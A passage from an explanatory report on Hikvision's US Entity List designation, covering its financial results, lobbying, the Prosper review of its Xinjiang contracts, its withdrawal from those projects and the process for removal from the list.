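| January–September 2020 | 42.0 | 8.4 | – | – | – |
| 2023 | about 89.4 | about 14.1 | – | over 10% | – |
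| 2024 | 92.5 | about 12.0 | 43.8% | over 10% | – |
| 2025 | 92.5 | 14.2 | 45.9% | over 10% | 20.5 |
| January–September 2026 | 74.0 | 12.9 | 49.6% | 12.6% | 33.3 |

Hikvision's revenue was 60% higher in 2025 than in 2019. When the US government announced the listing, Honovich predicted that its effect on Hikvision and Dahua would be "devastating", which proved wrong for Hikvision. He was right that Hikvision used many American suppliers, but the listing did not stop all of them from selling to it.

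Charles Shum and Simon Chan, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, made a more accurate forecast. On 8 October 2019 they wrote that as much as 80% of Hikvision's sales were insulated from the ban and that sales might keep rising over the next year. They also expected the company to find Chinese replacements in the medium term, though with weaker performance. Sales did rise over the following year. The 80% estimate is harder to check, because sales figures don't separate cameras the ban never affected from those Hikvision redesigned because of it.

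Hikvision's net profit margin fell from about 21.5% in 2019 to 13% in 2024. It recovered to 17.4% in the first nine months of 2026, still below the 2019 level.

Expensive replacement parts do not seem to be the main reason. They would normally reduce gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of products), which was only about 2.5 percentage points lower in 2024 than in the first half of 2019. By 2026 it was higher than before the listing.

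Research spending grew faster than revenue and accounts for some of the decline in net profit margin. Hikvision (2026) says it spent more than 10% of its revenue on research in each of the previous six years. Some of that money presumably paid for redesigns, but the company was also developing AI models and new products, and research's share of revenue had already risen from 7.6% in 2017 to 9.0% in 2018, before the listing.

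### Other explanations for the results

The pandemic could explain much of the slowdown in 2020. Revenue grew 5.5% in the first nine months, compared with nearly 16% in 2019. Growth recovered to 11.5% in the third quarter, while the listing was still in force.

Chinese public spending probably mattered more in later years. Dolphin Research, which publishes analysis for investors, blamed weak domestic sales in 2025 on tighter government payments and a slow economy. Hikvision also began to put profitability ahead of revenue growth in mid-2024, according to 每经网. Both changes are consistent with the company's 2025 results, in which revenue was flat and profit rose by 18.5%.

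Bans in other countries reduce sales of finished cameras directly, even when Hikvision has all the chips it needs. Huang said in October 2019 that the company's US business was already shrinking. Its total foreign sales still grew. Before the listing, they made up nearly 30% of about 50 billion yuan in revenue. In 2025, they reached 27.2 billion yuan, or 29.4% of a much larger total, according to SEN.news' *Hikvision Reports Flat Growth Improving Margins*. Growth in emerging markets may have hidden losses in the countries with bans.

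Hikvision's overall results are also a poor measure of how its cameras have fared, because they include newer businesses such as robots, thermal imaging, storage and smart-home devices. These businesses brought in 32.4% of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *海康威视前三季度净利同比大增近四成* (郑, 2026). Their sales rose 29% from a year earlier, while sales in the rest of the company grew by about 5%. Hikvision named thermal imaging as one of its growth areas in 2026, even though its thermal-imaging subsidiary, Hikmicro, has been on the Entity List since 2021.

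Isolating the effect of the listing would require comparing Hikvision with a similar company that BIS did not list. Dahua, Hikvision's closest rival, is unsuitable because BIS listed it on the same day.

Hikvision's inventory rose sharply in 2026, more likely because parts were scarce than because the company was again preparing for sanctions. In its third-quarter filing, *2026年三季度报告* (2026), Hikvision valued its inventory at 33.3 billion yuan, up from 20.5 billion at the end of 2025, and said spending on stock was the main reason its operating cash flow had fallen by 47%. According to brokers' research summarised in 中财网's *海康威视Q3收入提速 AI多维感知加速落地* (2026), the company kept deliveries steady while supplies were tight. Ambarella also warned investors in 2026 that memory chips were becoming scarce.

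## How Hikvision contested the listing and what removal requires

Hikvision lobbied against a listing for about a year and protested within a day of the announcement. It had also hired a prominent American lawyer to review its Xinjiang contracts, and it ended those contracts in December 2024. Hikvision still appears to be on the Entity List, and there is no public sign that it has formally asked to be removed.

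### The October 2019 statement

Hikvision told Chinese and foreign audiences slightly different things. Chinese state media reported on 8 October 2019 that the company considered the decision to have no basis in fact, according to Reuters' *China's Hikvision resolutely opposes U.S. blacklisting* (2019). Board secretary Huang Fanghong called it "groundless" in an interview for Lai and Lv's *Hikvision, iFlytek and Other Sanctioned Chinese Firms Protest US Trade Ban* (2019). In its more careful English statement, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Security industry reels from blacklisting of Hikvision, Dahua* (2019), Hikvision "strongly opposes" the decision but does not deny having the contracts. The company adds that it had spent 12 months talking to US officials "to clarify misunderstandings" and that the listing would hurt its American partners and the US economy.

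The claim that the decision had no basis in fact is hard to defend. Norway's Council on Ethics (2020), which advises the country's sovereign wealth fund, noted that Hikvision had confirmed the five Xinjiang projects in its half-year report for 2019. The council concluded that by taking part in them Hikvision "facilitates serious human rights abuse". The eight listed companies made a narrower, fairer complaint to China Daily, that the US government had not offered any factual evidence. BIS had published none about Hikvision.

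Hikvision had talked to US officials, as it claimed. Lobbying records show some of the contacts, and the company had already told the New York Times in May 2019 that it had "engaged with the U.S. government" since October 2018.

Hikvision was partly right about the harm to American companies. Shares in Ambarella, its chip supplier, fell by more than 11% after the announcement. The listing was less of a threat to dealers who sold Hikvision cameras, since they could still import them. Other US measures hurt that business more. On 2 December 2026, Security Today's *Hikvision to Withdraw from U.S. Security Camera Marketplace* reported that the company would stop supplying cameras to the US market, after years of tightening FCC restrictions and federal purchasing bans.

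Hikvision also warned that punishing it would deter global companies from communicating with the US government, but the company itself kept paying lobbyists after the listing.

### Lobbying and Beijing's response

Hikvision hired the lobbying firm Mercury Public Affairs in August 2018 for $70,000 a month, at first to work on the law that barred federal agencies from buying its cameras. IPVM found from disclosure filings that Mercury was soon working on Xinjiang too. In December 2018, Bryan Lanza, a Mercury lobbyist and former Trump campaign official, called Pam Pryor, a State Department adviser who had also worked on the campaign, about the "Hikvision Xinjiang issue". Hikvision spent $659,441 on Mercury between December 2018 and May 2019.

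The calls resumed on 22 May 2019, as news spread that the administration might blacklist the company. Lanza rang Pryor again, and Denny Rehberg, a former Republican congressman, called and texted Peter Krug about "possible Commerce Dept. actions against Hikvision". Krug was a legislative adviser at the Commerce Department's patent and trademark office, which does not decide export controls. The three firms then lobbying for Hikvision's US subsidiary were Mercury, Sidley Austin and Burson-Marsteller, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Tech Company In U.S. Crosshairs Spends Big on K Street* (2019).

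It is difficult to tell what the spending achieved, because the filings record who called whom but not what they discussed. The administration delayed action for several months, but IPVM attributed the delay to trade talks with China. Xinjiang sanctions were reportedly "ready to go" in June 2019 before officials shelved them.

After the listing, former senator David Vitter, by then at the lobbying firm Mercury, introduced himself on a conference call as "a proud member of the Hikvision team", according to IPVM's *Senator Vitter Becomes "Proud Member Of The Hikvision Team"*. In 2021 Mercury assigned a former Democratic congressman, Toby Moffett, to approach the State, Treasury and Commerce departments, according to *Chinese surveillance firm builds influence in Washington*. State and Commerce both vote on removals from the Entity List. Another former senator, Barbara Boxer, had registered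 to lobby for Hikvision but withdrew that January amid public criticism. The Justice Department later made Sidley Austin, which also lobbied for Hikvision, register as a foreign agent, according to Axios' *DOJ demands Hikvision lobbyists register as foreign agents* (2022). A registered firm can still lobby but must disclose much more about its work.

China's foreign ministry urged Washington to withdraw the October 2019 decision and stop interfering in China's internal affairs. China Daily quoted an expert who predicted that American suppliers such as Nvidia and Intel would "ultimately suffer". Beijing gave Huawei higher priority than Hikvision, however, and reportedly insisted that any trade deal include the removal of US sanctions on Huawei. The first-stage trade deal the two governments signed in January 2020 left Hikvision on the list.

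### The Prosper review

Hikvision's main answer to the human rights accusations was a review by Pierre-Richard Prosper, a United Nations war crimes prosecutor in the late 1990s and US ambassador-at-large for war crimes issues under George W. Bush. Hikvision retained him and his law firm, Arent Fox (now ArentFox Schiff), in January 2019, nine months before the listing. The company asked the firm to examine "relevant transactions" to help it screen its business better, according to a company statement carried by SecurityInformed.

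The review covered the five Xinjiang police projects. Prosper's team received at least 15,000 pages and read about 5,000 of them "line by line". Hikvision had a draft of the final report by April 2020, when it wrote in its *2019 Environmental, Social and Governance Report* that it was already acting on some recommendations. One was to set up a global advisory committee with experts in human rights, privacy and other fields.

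A year later Hikvision published one sentence of the findings, and the rest of the report has stayed secret. According to that sentence, the team did not find that the company had entered the projects "with the intent to knowingly engage in human rights abuses", had knowingly or intentionally committed abuses itself, or had acted in wilful disregard.

In 2023, IPVM obtained a recording of a talk Prosper had given in March at a Hikvision conference near Sydney. Axios' *Hikvision internal review found contracts targeted Uyghurs* (2023) reported that he said Hikvision had bid for about 15 projects in Xinjiang and won five. The Moyu contract worried him most because it "identified Uyghurs" and called for surveillance of religious facilities. He recalled telling the company "This is a problem" and "We're not going to absolve the company". Overall, his team thought Hikvision was not responsible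 for abuses but had missed warning signs.

This is much less flattering than the published sentence, but the two are compatible, because a company can fail to notice what a contract plainly says without intending any harm. Prosper also said that Hikvision built and handed over the systems without knowing how the government would use them, but he offered no documents to support this. That claim fits poorly with contracts that required Hikvision to maintain the systems for ten years or more.

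IPVM criticised the secrecy of the review and the wording of the published sentence, which does not deny that abuses took place. In a February 2023 meeting with Scotland's biometrics commissioner, Hikvision accepted that some people might reject the findings because it had paid for the research, and pointed to Prosper's reputation, according to The Intercept's *Leaked Tape Reveals How Spy Camera Firm Used Ex-U.S. Official* (2023).

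Prosper told the conference that Chinese companies had a "blind spot" because they heard about terrorism but not about foreign complaints of abuse. The Intercept countered that Hikvision had said in 2019 that it read every report about abuses "seriously". The 2019 statement shows that Hikvision's managers knew about the accusations for more than five years before they gave up the contracts, though it does not prove what they knew when they signed them in 2017.

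Prosper's published finding is about intent, which the test for listing does not require. Even a fully independent review that reached the same conclusion would therefore not have been enough to undo the listing.

### The withdrawal from Xinjiang

Hikvision announced the end of the five contracts in a stock exchange filing, *关于终止五个 PPP 项目合同的公告* (2024), dated 14 December 2024. Reuters (2024) reported the filing the day before that date. Hikvision had finished building the systems in 2018 and owed 10 to 20 years of maintenance, depending on the project. It said that both sides had agreed to terminate the contracts and that this would not significantly affect its finances.

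The five project companies, which BIS listed in March 2023, will settle their debts and do no other business.

Hikvision did not disclose why it was leaving, what the local governments paid it, or who would maintain the systems. It also did not mention removing any equipment, so the cameras presumably stayed in place. The announcement covered only these five contracts and contained no promise to stop selling cameras in Xinjiang.

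Hikvision's motive for cancelling the five Xinjiang contracts is also uncertain. Biometric Update's *Hikvision cancels 5 biometric surveillance contracts in Xinjiang* suggested that the company was trying to head off further sanctions before Donald Trump returned to office, but noted that many Chinese local governments were short of money. Counties that had promised Hikvision years of payments may have been glad to end the contracts. Its rival Dahua announced its exit from five Xinjiang projects ten days later, also without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *China’s Dahua Technology to exit projects in Xinjiang*. The timing suggests that the two companies faced a shared pressure, which could have come from Washington or from the counties' budgets.

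### How a company gets off the list

Section 744.16 of the EAR lets any listed organisation ask for removal or for a change to its entry. The process has four steps:

1. The company writes to the chair of the End-User Review Committee and gives its reasons.
2. The departments on the committee review the request.
3. The committee votes, and every department must agree to the removal. A department that objects to the outcome can take the dispute to more senior officials and ultimately to the President.
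4. The Commerce Department sends the company its decision in writing. If the company succeeds, BIS publishes a rule that deletes its entry.

BIS estimates that a request takes 15 hours to prepare. A request from Hikvision seems likely to take longer, because its lawyers had 15,000 pages to deal with on Xinjiang alone.

The regulation does not prescribe what evidence a company must supply, but past decisions give some idea. When BIS removed a Chinese organisation in November 2025, it found no "significant risk" of involvement in activities contrary to US interests, according to its *Revisions to the Entity List*. KPMG's *U.S. BIS removes entity, aliases from Entity List* (2025) reports that the organisation had promised to improve its export compliance. A request therefore has to persuade officials about the company's future conduct as well as address its past conduct.

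Hikvision's best evidence would be its withdrawal from Xinjiang. In 2020 the Council on Ethics considered the company's contribution to abuses "ongoing" because it was committed to operating and maintaining the five projects, and that commitment has ended. Hikvision could also cite its compliance department and its 2020 statement that its products no longer identified ethnic minorities. To convince the committee, it would probably have to share the full Prosper report and account for any remaining police business in the region.

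Officials would also have reasons to distrust Hikvision's assurances. After the listing, the company deleted online evidence of a research base in Xinjiang, according to IPVM's *Hikvision Hides Xinjiang R&D Activities*. It had also disclosed the five police projects in each of the previous four years but left them out of its 2022 annual report, even though the contracts were still running.

If the committee refused, the courts would probably offer Hikvision little help, because the limits on judicial review that the court applied in the Changji Esquel case should cover a refused removal as well as a listing. Hikvision might raise a constitutional claim, though foreign companies have limited constitutional protection. In February 2023, it sued the FCC and the US government over a separate restriction, the ban on new approvals for its equipment.

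### Two removals compared

Sandvine, a Canadian company that makes equipment for inspecting internet traffic, got off the list by changing its business. BIS listed it in February 2024 for supplying technology that Egypt used for censorship and surveillance, according to a summary of the rule by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Sandvine faced the same presumption of denial as Hikvision. BIS removed it in October 2024, after it had left 32 countries, begun leaving 24 more and brought human rights experts into its decision-making.

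Sandvine's case shows that a surveillance supplier can get off the list within eight months by reforming. Hikvision would find this much harder because it is state-controlled and earns most of its revenue in China, whereas the authoritarian governments Sandvine stopped serving were foreign customers. Hikvision has ended five contracts, a small step compared with Sandvine's withdrawal from 56 countries.

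In 2020, BIS listed the Institute of Forensic Science, part of China's Ministry of Public Security, over abuses in Xinjiang. It removed the institute in November 2023, just after President Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed to resume cooperation against the fentanyl trade. Chinese officials had complained that the listing obstructed anti-drug work. The State Department defended the removal by citing what China would do about the chemicals used to make fentanyl, not any change in Xinjiang.

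Hikvision could in principle benefit from a similar bargain. Washington and Beijing still trade export controls for other concessions. In November 2026 they extended the suspension of several measures against each other, including the Affiliates Rule (Ma, 2026, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*). But the institute was useful to the United States in fighting drugs, and Hikvision has nothing comparable to offer, so Beijing would have to give up something else. An American president would also have to defend removing Hikvision at home, where the company's critics have included Marco Rubio, who became Secretary of State in January 2025.

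### Hikvision's status in late 2026

There is no public record of a removal request from Hikvision. The company could still have made one, because BIS publishes successful removals but not the requests it refuses.

There is no report that BIS has removed Hikvision. Removals have been rare. BIS made one in November 2025 and none in the first half of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier (2026). It removed a Turkish company in August 2026, according to Learn Laws' *U.S. Commerce Department Removes Turkish Entity From Export Control Entity List* (2026). If the committee removed Hikvision, the company's separately listed subsidiaries would stay on the list unless the committee voted to remove them too.
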